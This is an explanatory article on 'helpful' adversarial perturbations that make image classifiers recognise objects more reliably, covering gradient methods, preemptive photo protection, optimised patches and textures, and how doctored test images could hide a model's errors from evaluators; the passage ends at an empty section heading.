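# Using adversarial perturbations to make objects easier for machine-learning models to recognise

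## What adversarial perturbations are, and how the method runs in reverse

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are changes to photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a pattern that, when added to a picture of a panda, leads an image-recognition network to label it a gibbon. The pattern changes each pixel by roughly the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record, and people cannot see it.

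The formula behind such a pattern contains a plus sign. Changing it to a minus sign yields a pattern that makes the right answer more probable. Researchers have applied this reversed version to photographs, stickers, the surfaces of objects, traffic signs, clothing and live video of faces. Its names include "unadversarial examples" (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020, *Unadversarial Examples*), "assistive signals" (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*) and "amicable aid" (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021, *Amicable Aid*). Some people also use the word "angelic". Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, use the term "hypocritical examples" and worry that someone might doctor test images so that a bad model passes its evaluation.

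The definitions differ slightly in which cases they count. Pestana and colleagues require that the model was already right and now gives the right answer a higher probability, while Tao and colleagues require that the model was wrong and is now right. Kim and colleagues count both. All of these are helpful perturbations, meaning changes that come from the same optimisation and make the right answer more likely.

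### Scores, loss and two kinds of gradient

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier combines these with its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, to produce one score for each class it can recognise, such as tabby cat, warplane or coffee pot. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and "confidence" in this literature usually means that probability.

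The loss is a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right answer. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

The loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per number, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls across a large collection of images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of notes for an MIT course, describes an attack as holding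 the weights fixed and searching over the input instead. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so an attacker or a helper needs only the tools that anyone who trains a network already has.

### The two optimisation problems

Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the classifier with its weights frozen, L for the loss and δ (delta) for the change to the image. Then the two problems are:

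- **Adversarial:** choose δ, within the budget, to *maximise* L(f(x + δ), y).
- **Helpful:** choose δ, within the budget, to *minimise* L(f(x + δ), y).

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel, or the image as a whole, may change. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists the three usual ways to measure the change: the number of pixels altered, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any single pixel value. Most of the formulas below use the third, which lets every pixel change by up to ε.

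An attack needs such a limit because otherwise the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the correct answer. But the change can be visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say it is a common misunderstanding that the change must be invisible, since the definition requires an error by the model and does not mention what people can see.

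As Pestana and colleagues point out, someone trying to aid recognition has even less reason than an attacker to hide the perturbation. The budget can instead allow any colours within a set square. The result is a patch, a small optimised image that someone prints or pastes onto part of a scene or object. Salman and colleagues, who made such patches for everyday objects, explain that designers control an object, such as a landing pad or a toy car, but not the weather, the background or the camera. If they controlled every pixel of the final image, they could simply write the label into it.

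### One step, or many small ones

The simplest way to attack either problem is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, throw away everything except whether each slope is positive or negative, and move every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that its sign indicates:

adversarial: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

helpful: x − ε · sign(∇ₓL)

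Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss changed linearly with the pixels, no other change within the budget could do better, because moving a pixel by less than ε would leave part of the budget unused.

Loss surfaces of deep networks curve, though, and a gradient computed at the starting image may be a poor guide a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

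xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ ± α · sign(∇ₓL at xₜ))

The plus sign gives the attack and the minus sign gives the helpful version. The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" moves any pixel value outside the budget or the valid image range to the nearest permitted value. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and took 100 steps of 0.0005. Although the method's name includes "descent", an attack climbs the loss, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes as descent on the negative of the loss. The helpful version descends the loss itself.

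Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that an attacker using only gradients will seldom find much better perturbations than PGD does.

The reversed step is older than most of the names above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used a single reversed step to detect pictures unlike anything in a network's training data. They had no labels for the incoming pictures, so they pushed each one towards the class the network already favoured. Familiar pictures tended to gain more confidence than unfamiliar ones, which widened the gap between the two groups. Combined with a rescaling of the scores, the push cut the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted as familiar from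 34.7% to 4.3% in one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. A push towards the favoured class strengthens a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so making an object easier to recognise correctly requires knowing its label beforehand.

### A worked example

A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs can decide between two classes by multiplying each input by a weight, then adding the products and a constant to get a score, s. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns that score into the probability of the correct class. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.001 and an image starts with a score of 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62.

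Suppose each pixel value can change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Raising every value whose weight is positive and lowering every value whose weight is negative helps the model recognise the object. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score, but the 150,528 changes together add about 1.5. Making the opposite changes to the original image subtracts about 1.5.

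| Image | Score | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| With helpful perturbation | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| With adversarial perturbation | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that the score can change by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Larger images have more inputs, so the score can change more even when no single pixel does.

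Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically moves by about 0.004 instead of 1.5. The larger change comes from matching the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of test images. When they applied the sign method with a fairly large ε of 0.25, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits.

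### Where deep networks depart from the symmetry

In the linear example, the helpful and harmful perturbations change the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. Even here, the harmful perturbation raises the loss by 0.84 while the helpful one lowers it by only 0.35, because the loss cannot go below zero.

Deep networks add a bigger complication. Many are piecewise linear: the output follows a straight line within a small region of possible images and bends at the border with the next region. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the simple account to carry over. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this by computing every bend in the output along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. If the argument held strictly, there would be none. They found many, more than on a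 path of equal length in a random direction, and the gradient along the way differed from its starting value by over 250% on average. So the linear example explains well why tiny changes can add up, but it is poor at predicting by how much. Because of these bends, a step backwards also isn't guaranteed to undo what a step forwards does. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured only the attacker's path, so it remains unknown how much the output bends along the helper's.

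PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, nevertheless works about as well as possible in both directions. Tao and colleagues tested both on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The network correctly classified 95.41% of the unaltered test images, 0.00% of the adversarial versions and 100.00% of the versions altered to help it.

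The tasks also differ in what counts as success. An ordinary, or untargeted, attack succeeds if the model assigns the image to any wrong class. A helpful perturbation has to produce one particular class, the correct one, so Tao and colleagues compare it to a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses a specific wrong class in advance. Helping seems to be easier, though. On networks trained to resist perturbations, they found that helpful perturbations succeeded much more often than targeted attacks, perhaps because the image already contains some evidence for its true class.

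The difference matters more when a single pattern has to work on many images. Kim and colleagues explain that a shared attack only has to push each image out of the region where the model labels it correctly, and almost anywhere outside will do. A shared helpful perturbation must leave each image inside its own correct region, even though it moves them all by the same amount in the same direction. They found helpful patterns hard to obtain for ordinary networks, and made it easier by training networks on specially altered data.

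### Access, transfer and robustness

Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning that whoever makes the perturbation can compute the model's gradients. With black-box access they cannot, and at best they can submit images and see the model's answers. They can often still succeed by making the perturbation with a different model, because its effect may transfer to the one they are targeting. Elsayed and colleagues review evidence that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another with a different design, and sometimes even a decision tree. Optimising a perturbation against five models at once makes it more likely to fool a sixth. Pestana and colleagues hope that helpful perturbations will also transfer, so that a carmaker could change how its cars look to make them easier for other companies' vision systems to recognise.

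A robust model is one trained on adversarial perturbations so that small changes do not alter its answers. In Mądry and colleagues' method, PGD finds the worst perturbation it can for each training image, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Their robust CIFAR-10 model still got only 46% of images right under their strongest white-box attack, and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. Small helpful changes also have less effect on robust models, according to Tao and colleagues, though a non-negligible part of the effect remains.

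Robustness in this sense is separate from resistance to common corruptions, which are non-malicious changes to an image caused by fog, snow, blur or sensor noise. The standard test of resistance to corruptions is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Researchers often explain why adversarial perturbations work by referring to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

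### Older markers for machines

People were labelling objects for machines long before this method existed. A QR code stores text in a grid of black and white squares. AprilTags, which the roboticist Edwin Olson introduced in 2011, are simpler printed squares that let a robot work out its position relative to the tag. Engineers call such reference marks fiducial markers. Salman and colleagues mention practical weaknesses such as short detection ranges and lower accuracy at awkward viewing angles.

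An ordinary image classifier can't decode a QR code, so somebody has to build software that finds and decodes it. A helpful perturbation needs no such software, because its maker fits it to an existing model without changing the model. But a perturbation fitted to one classifier may not work on another, whereas any QR reader built to the published standard can decode any QR code.

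## Changing a whole image towards its known label

Kim and colleagues tested the reversed method most directly. They used the correct label of each ordinary test photograph to alter every pixel in it, then counted how many of the altered photographs the networks classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, three widely used designs.

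### Weak aid and strong aid

Kim and colleagues ran the helpful version of PGD for 100 steps, each a hundredth of the budget ε, and tried two budgets. In "weak aid", ε is 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 brightness scale of an image file, and the change is hard to see. In "strong aid", ε is 10, and the change wipes out the picture.

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so no pixel can move by more than 1 and a budget of 10 never limits the change. The budget matters only because it affects the step size. At 0.1 per step, ten steps can take a pixel from black to white. Strong aid can therefore turn the photograph into any other image.

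| Photographs | Network | Unaltered | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 72.30% | 100% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 78.79% | 100% | 97.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.89% | 100% | 99.48% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 71.59% | 100% | 77.59% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 76.15% | 100% | 87.62% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100% | 91.53% |

On ImageNet, the average probability that ResNet50 gave the correct class also rose, from 0.69 without aid to 1.00 with weak aid and 0.85 with strong aid. VGG16 had misclassified one otterhound as a Dandie Dinmont terrier. With either kind of aid, it classified the image as an otterhound with full confidence, even though the strongly aided picture no longer looks like a dog.

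The larger budget gives the worse result, which is surprising because every weakly aided image also fits within the strong budget. The best possible strongly aided image therefore can't be worse than the best weakly aided one. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse result to the large changes at each step, which is very likely right. The steps are 200 times larger than in weak aid, and a gradient is unreliable over that distance. The 87.62% therefore reflects a poor search, and smaller steps would probably have raised it.

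### The manifold account

Most possible grids of pixels look like static on an old television. Photographs of real things occupy a tiny part of the space of possible grids, which researchers often picture as a thin curved sheet called the data manifold. Training uses only points on this sheet, but the trained network assigns a class to every point in the space, including those far from any photograph.

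In this view, an attack moves an image off the sheet and across a boundary into the region of a wrong class. Kim and colleagues propose that their aid also moves the image off the sheet, but in a direction that keeps it in the region of the right class, or brings it there if it started elsewhere. Strong aid moves the image further in that direction. That would explain how an image can become unrecognisable to people while the network's confidence in its label increases.

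As evidence, they estimated how far the altered CIFAR-100 images lay from the sheet and found that the distance grew with ε. This fits the account but hardly tests it, because stronger random noise would also move an image further from the sheet.

### One pattern for many images

The methods so far use a separate perturbation for each photograph. A "universal" perturbation is one fixed pattern for a whole collection, and attackers have found such patterns for years. A universal perturbation that helps recognition is harder to find than one that harms it, because every image must end up with its own correct label.

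A linear classifier illustrates the imbalance, because adding a fixed pattern changes its class scores by the same amounts for every image. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes and a strong pattern raises the score of one class above all the rest. The model then gives that answer for every image and is wrong on 99% of them, so the pattern is an almost perfect attack but almost useless as help. A deep network's response does depend on the image, so a single pattern might help it recognise both cats and trucks.

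Kim and colleagues looked for such patterns by averaging the gradient over all the images in a set. They also altered the network's training images, using principal component analysis to describe each one as a sum of components, ordered by how much real images vary along each. They kept the first 500, 800 or 1,000 components, replaced the next ten with strong random noise and dropped the rest. The noise carries no information about the class, so a network trained on these images should learn class boundaries at right angles to the sheet of real photographs. An image can then be moved far off the sheet without crossing a boundary.

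They tested this on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, 1,000 that it had got wrong, and the two sets together. The retrained networks did better than the ordinary one, especially with large budgets. But the researchers scored each pattern on the same images they had used to find it, so it is unknown whether the pattern would help with a new photograph. The correctly classified set is also a lenient test, because accuracy there starts at 100% and a pattern succeeds if it does no damage.

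### What 100% accuracy measures

The 100s in the table show that the procedure could adjust the pixels until the network output the label Kim and colleagues had supplied. Ordinary accuracy measures how well a network classifies photographs without being given the answer. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which an image made of 150,528 adjustable numbers can easily hold. Someone who already knew that a photograph showed an otterhound could record that just as well in the file name. If the label supplied for that photograph were "teapot", the same 100 steps would be a targeted attack.

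The best evidence for this objection comes from Tao and colleagues, who applied helpful perturbations to networks that had learned nothing useful. The table gives their results for a simple four-layer network on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

| What the network learned from | Unaltered images | Helped images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 8.56% | 99.56% |
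| Random pixels in place of photographs | 8.53% | 86.75% |
| Photographs with random labels | 9.92% | 100.00% |
| Photographs with correct labels | 58.09% | 99.31% |

On the changed images, the network with random weights scored slightly higher than the properly trained one. A network's score on such images therefore provides almost no information about what the network has learned.

Some untrained networks were harder to steer. An untrained WideResNet, a much deeper design, reached only 41% accuracy on the same images, and an untrained ResNet-18 reached 4.5% on a harder set with 200 classes. Tao and colleagues suggest that badly scaled starting weights may be the cause. After the ResNet-18 was trained on random labels, changing the images raised its accuracy from 0.48% to 99.99%. Training therefore helps, apparently by making the output respond strongly to small changes in the pixels, but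 the labels don't have to be correct.

Without the true label, the gain in accuracy disappears. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) describes a defence against attacks. The defence pushes each image towards the class the classifier already favours, as the reversed step of Liang and colleagues does, and leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged.

Helpful perturbations are still useful when one party knows what something is and another party's model has to recognise it from an image. A road authority knows that it is putting up a stop sign, and a manufacturer knows what it makes. Live video of a face is different because nobody has labelled the next frame before it arrives.

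The designer of a typeface knows which character each shape represents. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) slightly altered the shapes of 62 printed characters and trained a classifier along with them, simulating the tilt, blur and noise of a scanned page. The classifier misread 0.73% of the altered characters, a small improvement on the 0.89% of ordinary characters that an ordinary classifier misread. The gain against tampering was larger. Frosio and Kautz could guarantee that an attacker who changed each pixel value by up to 0.1 would succeed on no more than 4.20% of the altered characters. For a classifier trained for robustness on ordinary characters, the guaranteed limit was 13.85%.

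### Protecting a photograph before anyone tampers with it

People who share photographs often don't have labels for them, but they have the photographs before any attacker does. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) tries to use this advantage. The attacker intercepts photographs on their way to a social media site and perturbs them so that the site's automatic tagging mislabels them, perhaps in a way that insults the person who posted them. The defence slightly alters each photograph before it leaves the owner's device, so that the later attack fails. The owner then discards the original.

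An ordinary helpful perturbation looks for a nearby image with a low loss. That may not be enough, because the low point could be a narrow pit with high ground all around it, and the attacker will move the image again. Moon and colleagues instead look for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Write d for the owner's change, a for the attacker's and ŷ for the label to be protected. The problem is then:

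choose d to minimise [ the maximum over a of L(f(x + d + a), ŷ) ]

The owner's change and the attacker's change must each stay within a budget. The two budgets could differ, but they were the same in all the experiments.

The method runs one search inside another. The inner search simulates an attacker by starting from a random point near the current version of the photograph and taking 20 PGD steps to increase the loss. The outer search then computes how the loss at the attacked image depends on the current version, changes the current version to lower that loss, and brings the result back within the owner's budget. The outer search repeats this 100 times, with a new attack each time, so the simulated attacks alone require about 2,000 gradient calculations per photograph.

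In principle, the outer gradient should account for how the attack would change as the photograph changes, which involves second derivatives of the loss. When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, these second derivatives disappear, because each attack step uses only the sign of the gradient and a sign stays constant under tiny changes. When the budget limits the Euclidean distance, they remain. Moon and colleagues left them out in that case because they found that including them could make the updates extremely large.

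The label ŷ is the classifier's own prediction on the original photograph. If the classifier takes an otterhound for a terrier, the procedure will defend "terrier". This costs something, but it also means that the known-label objection doesn't apply, since the true answer never enters the process. The results bear this out. Accuracy without an attack is the same before and after protection, and the whole gain appears under attack:

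| Photographs and budget | No attack | Attacked, unprotected | Attacked, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% |

The attack in this table is AutoAttack, a standard tool that combines four attacks. The scores in the first column are modest because the classifiers are robust models.

These results are for an attacker who has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that the owner has altered the photograph. Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who does know, and who runs the protection backwards to reconstruct the original and then attacks the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy against this attacker is 86.72%, the same as with no attack.

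This is because an attack counted only if its result lay within the budget of the original photograph, which the attacker had never seen, and most attempts landed just outside. Somebody who only wants an offensive tag on a stranger's picture wouldn't care about that rule. They could also ignore the reconstruction and attack the protected picture directly, so 81.70% is the better figure to rely on. When the budget limited Euclidean distance, knowing about the protection did help the attacker. Accuracy was 79.48%, compared with 83.56% when the attacker was uninformed and 71.21% with no protection.

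The protection also works with classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. On ImageNet, with a Euclidean budget of 3, Moon and colleagues raised the accuracy of a smoothed classifier under attack from 8.61% to 57.24%.

They also trained classifiers for use with protected photographs. For each training image, they first took a step that made it easier to classify, then attacked the result and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. This method requires only the protected version of each image to be far from a decision boundary, whereas standard adversarial training requires this of the original image, which tends to lower accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack rose from 56.24% to 61.01%, and accuracy on protected images under attack rose from 47.14%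 to 48.24%.

When the perturbation budgets were large enough for the changes to be visible, colours became more vivid, outlines became crisper, and features such as the snow on a mountain or the colour of a fox's fur stood out more. A person might make similar edits to bring out the subject of a photograph.

### Faster protection, and where it stops working

Simulating a hundred rounds of attack for each image takes a lot of computation. Frosio and Kautz replaced the search with a second neural network, which takes an image and produces the protective change in a single pass. They also replaced the simulated attacks with a calculation that bounds the classifier's output over every attack within the budget. This gives a certified error, which is the share of test images for which the calculation cannot rule out a successful attack.

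They tried this both with and without the true label, so comparing the results shows roughly how much the label contributes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by 8/255 and the defender by four times as much.

| Protection | Error, no attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.60% | 67.11% |
| Computed by the second network, without the label | 50.91% | 57.75% |
| Computed for each image from its true label | 45.68% | 49.74% |

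Without an attack, the label-based version reduced the error by 8.9 percentage points and the label-free version by 3.7. Much of the difference presumably comes from knowing the label, though a search tailored to each image may also be more thorough than a single pass. The label-free result is interesting because nobody supplies a label at the time of use. But the second network learned from labelled training images, and may have learned to recognise some of the objects itself. Training it jointly with the classifier worked better still, with an error of 35.26% and a certified error of 42.76%.

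*Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the gradient search but cuts it to two steps. An accurate classifier supplies the label, and a small robust model supplies the gradients. The model that later classifies the photograph can be one that the photograph's owner has never had access to. The method steadies each gradient by averaging it over 20 noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10 it takes 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 33.92 seconds for the method of Moon and colleagues.

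The faster method also protected images better. Across ten robust models that weren't used to make the perturbations, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.0% to 78.3%, compared with 73.1% for the older method. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 90.3% to 94.2%, probably because of the separate classifier. Wang and colleagues chose it for accuracy and didn't need it to be robust, so it can correctly classify images that the robust models get wrong, and the perturbation then steers the robust models towards its answers. This is the same effect as using a known label, except that the label comes from a more accurate model instead of a person.

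Their results also raise doubt about whether the nested search was needed. They describe their two steps as different in kind, with one lowering the loss and the other raising it as an attacker would, then reversing the move. A single step of either kind does much the same thing, and in their tests each alone gave 86.5% accuracy under a PGD attack. Both together gave 88.1%, compared with 84.5% for the nested search and 77.1% for no protection. A 100-step helpful perturbation adapted from the work of Salman and colleagues gave only 77.8%, so simple descent isn't always enough. But a single reversed step, with gradients from a well-chosen robust model and labels from an accurate classifier, did better than the nested search.

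The protection fails, however, on models without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues raised an ordinary WideResNet's accuracy under attack only from 0.0% to 0.4%, or to 0.6% when they used the WideResNet's own gradients. They explain that an ordinary network can go wrong in so many directions within the budget that one fixed change blocks only a few of them. Frosio and Kautz found the same with handwritten digits. When they left an ordinary classifier unchanged, the certified error stayed at 100% however much they allowed the images to change. An owner who protects a photograph therefore relies on the website to run a robust model.

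An attacker can also try to undo the protection. Wang and colleagues found that protecting an image a second time adds nearly the same pattern again, so subtracting that pattern from the protected image recovers something close to the original. When the attacker had the exact model used to compute the protection, this cut accuracy under attack from 86.3% to 76.2%, slightly above the 74.0% for unprotected images. It did not work without that model, which is a reason for owners to keep the model private.

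Websites usually recompress the pictures people upload, which may damage the protection. Wang and colleagues report that heavy JPEG compression distorted their images but did not cancel the protection. They attribute this to the robust model, whose perturbations follow the shapes of objects and look less like noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, however, reports that in the related case of hiding faces from recognition software, recompression and automatic face restoration erase raw pixel noise. Newer methods therefore put the change into coarser patterns or frequency bands that are more likely to survive.

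### Hiding a model's errors from its testers

Anyone who holds the labels of a test set can also use them to make a bad model look good. Before approving a model, a company or regulator will normally run it on test images and reject it if it makes too many mistakes. Tao and colleagues asked what happens if a "false friend" of the model has altered those images. The labels are still correct and the images look normal, so checking them by hand doesn't reveal the changes.

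They suggest two ways this might happen. Testers often collect images from the internet, where anybody can plant altered ones. A self-driving car may have to pass a trial on a designated route, where someone posing as a road cleaner could add a pattern to a stop sign.

For their main demonstration, they set a hypothetical pass mark of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and prepared five ResNet-18 networks. One was trained on good data, one on images of random pixels, one on random labels, and one on images altered to spoil the training. The fifth was untrained. All five failed on unaltered test images, with the best scoring 94.4%. After they changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, three passed with 100%, including the network trained on random labels, which had scored 9.8% before.

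The natural defence is to make the model less sensitive to small changes. Tao and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of a model's mistakes that perturbations can turn into right answers. The share was 100% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 84.08% on unaltered images to 96.92% on perturbed ones, so the perturbations still hid about four in five of its mistakes.

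This is partly because adversarial training aims to stop right answers from becoming wrong, and its objective doesn't penalise wrong answers that a small change would correct. A variant called TRADES penalises any change in the model's output within the budget, including changes towards the right answer, and this reduced the share of hidden mistakes to about three in four.

Tao and colleagues also designed a training method for this threat specifically. It computes a helpful perturbation for each training image and penalises the model if its output on the helped image differs from its output on the original. The more weight they put on this penalty, the fewer mistakes a false friend could hide, and the more mistakes the model made:

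| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy on unaltered images | Share of mistakes that can be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.38% | 100% |
| 20 | 86.15% | 82% |
| 40 | 81.19% | 69% |
| 100 | 73.65% | 46% |

This is a poor trade-off for anyone who wants a good model, since the errors become harder to hide partly because the model makes nearly five times as many. TRADES has a similar but slightly worse trade-off. An architecture that limits how fast its output can change guaranteed that nearly half of its errors could not be hidden by any perturbation within the budget, but it did worse than the specially trained networks against actual perturbations.

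A tester could instead attack the test images and see whether the good score survives. Tao and colleagues left open whether a false friend could fake that result too. Work on protecting photographs suggests that one could for robust models, because Moon and colleagues raised accuracy under attack without using the true labels. The check looks much more promising for ordinary networks, because attempts to protect them have had little success.

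The simplest precaution is to control the test images. In their experiments, Tao and colleagues computed each perturbation from the finished model's gradients, so the false friend needed both the model and the images before the test. Testing on new photographs, taken after the developers hand over the model and kept from them, would rule this out. A perturbation made with a similar model might still transfer, but Tao and colleagues did not test this. Training data also needs protection, since *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that adding the same kind of helpful-looking change to it can defeat adversarial training.

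## Patches and surface textures designed for everyday objects

Salman and colleagues, from MIT and Microsoft Research, proposed using an image classifier to compute patterns that make objects easier for it to recognise. Their example is a landing pad that a company's drones must find in bad weather. The company could paint the pad bright yellow, but yellow is a guess based on human eyesight, and classifiers rely on partly different features from people.

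"Unadversarial Examples: Designing Objects for Robust Vision" changes the object and leaves the classifier unchanged, since a road engineer, for example, can redesign a sign but can't retrain the networks in passing cars. It presents both patches, which go on part of an object, and textures, which cover its whole surface.

### How to make a patch

Each class gets its own patch. To make one for tigers, the method starts with a small square of random colours and repeats four steps:

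1. Select training photographs of tigers.
2. Paste the square onto each photograph at a random position, angle and size.
3. Compute the classifier's average loss on these photographs, with "tiger" as the correct label.
4. Move every pixel value in the square one step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Write p for the patch, T for the random rotation, scaling and shift, and m for a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The pasted photograph and the update are then:

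pasted photograph = x · (1 − T(m)) + T(p) · T(m)

p ← p − η · sign(∇ₚL)

Here η (eta) is the step size and ∇ₚL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch. The update is the same reversed step as before, but one pattern now has to work on every photograph in its class. Random placement stops the pattern from depending on a particular position or background. Attackers use the same technique, called expectation over transformation (EoT), to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Salman and colleagues went through the training photographs 30 times, although the patches stopped improving within the first ten passes.

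A small patch can have a large effect because it can use any colours. In the earlier linear example, a slight change to the whole picture added about 1.5 to the score. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has only 7,500 values, but if their average weight is also 0.001, moving each value by 0.5 in the helpful direction adds 3.75.

### How to make a texture

A texture is a flat image that wraps around a three-dimensional computer model, as a label wraps around a bottle. This model, called a mesh, is made of many small polygons. In each round, the method places the mesh at a random position and angle in front of a random photograph, renders the scene, and gives the picture to the classifier.

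Improving the texture requires knowing how each texture pixel affects the loss. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rendered picture, but ordinary rendering software doesn't provide a way to trace that gradient back to the texture. Salman and colleagues solved this by rendering the object a second time with a texture in which each point's colour encodes its coordinates. The colours in the second picture show which texture pixel appears at each place in the first.

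To compute the gradient, they then treated each picture pixel as a copy of its texture pixel, ignoring lighting and warping. The classifier still receives the realistic rendering, so the approximation affects only the direction of each step. The method works for any object, provided someone can model it in three dimensions.

### Accuracy on ImageNet, in clear pictures and corrupted ones

In their main benchmark, Salman and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that they had not used to make the patches and pasted onto each one a patch for its correct class. A patch covering 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels, raised accuracy by 26.3%. Larger patches, covering up to 45% of the picture, raised it further.

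It isn't clear what the 26.3% refers to. The main text describes the classifier as a ResNet-50, which gets about 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, so it could not gain 26.3 percentage points. The appendix labels its more detailed ImageNet charts as results for ResNet-18, a smaller network that starts at about 70% and could improve that much. The figure could also be a relative gain for ResNet-50. Both readings put accuracy with the patch at about 96%.

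They also tested the patches on their own version of ImageNet-C. They pasted on the patch before corrupting the picture, so simulated fog, for example, covered the patch too. Neither the classifier nor the patches had been trained on these corruptions. The 5% patch raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. This gain is larger than on clear pictures at least partly because the classifier makes more mistakes on corrupted ones, which leaves more to correct.

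As in the experiments on whole images, the person who adds the patch already knows the label. The patches should therefore be compared with other ways of attaching a label to a picture, three of which Salman and colleagues tried.

The most obvious alternative to a patch is a QR code. In one test, a QR code for each ImageNet class was pasted onto images, put through the same corruptions as the patches and read with standard software. The QR codes did much worse than the patches, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The smallest standard QR code is 21 squares across, so at 50 pixels wide each square is only about two pixels across, even before any blur. Someone labelling a real object could print the code larger or bring the camera closer. The test also relied on the QR reader alone, whereas an engineer could run an ordinary classifier alongside it for when the code is unreadable.

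Another option is to paste on a small photograph of the right kind of object. A test of this used the training image with the lowest loss for each class, to check that optimisation adds something beyond what such a photograph provides. These results appear only as charts. A randomly chosen training image did worse than the lowest-loss one.

They also gave each class a fixed square of random noise and trained a new classifier on photographs carrying these squares. Although this classifier could learn during training which class each square represented, it did worse under every kind of corruption than an ordinary network with optimised patches. Blur and fog may destroy fine noise more easily than the patterns that optimisation finds.

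### Vehicles in a simulated city

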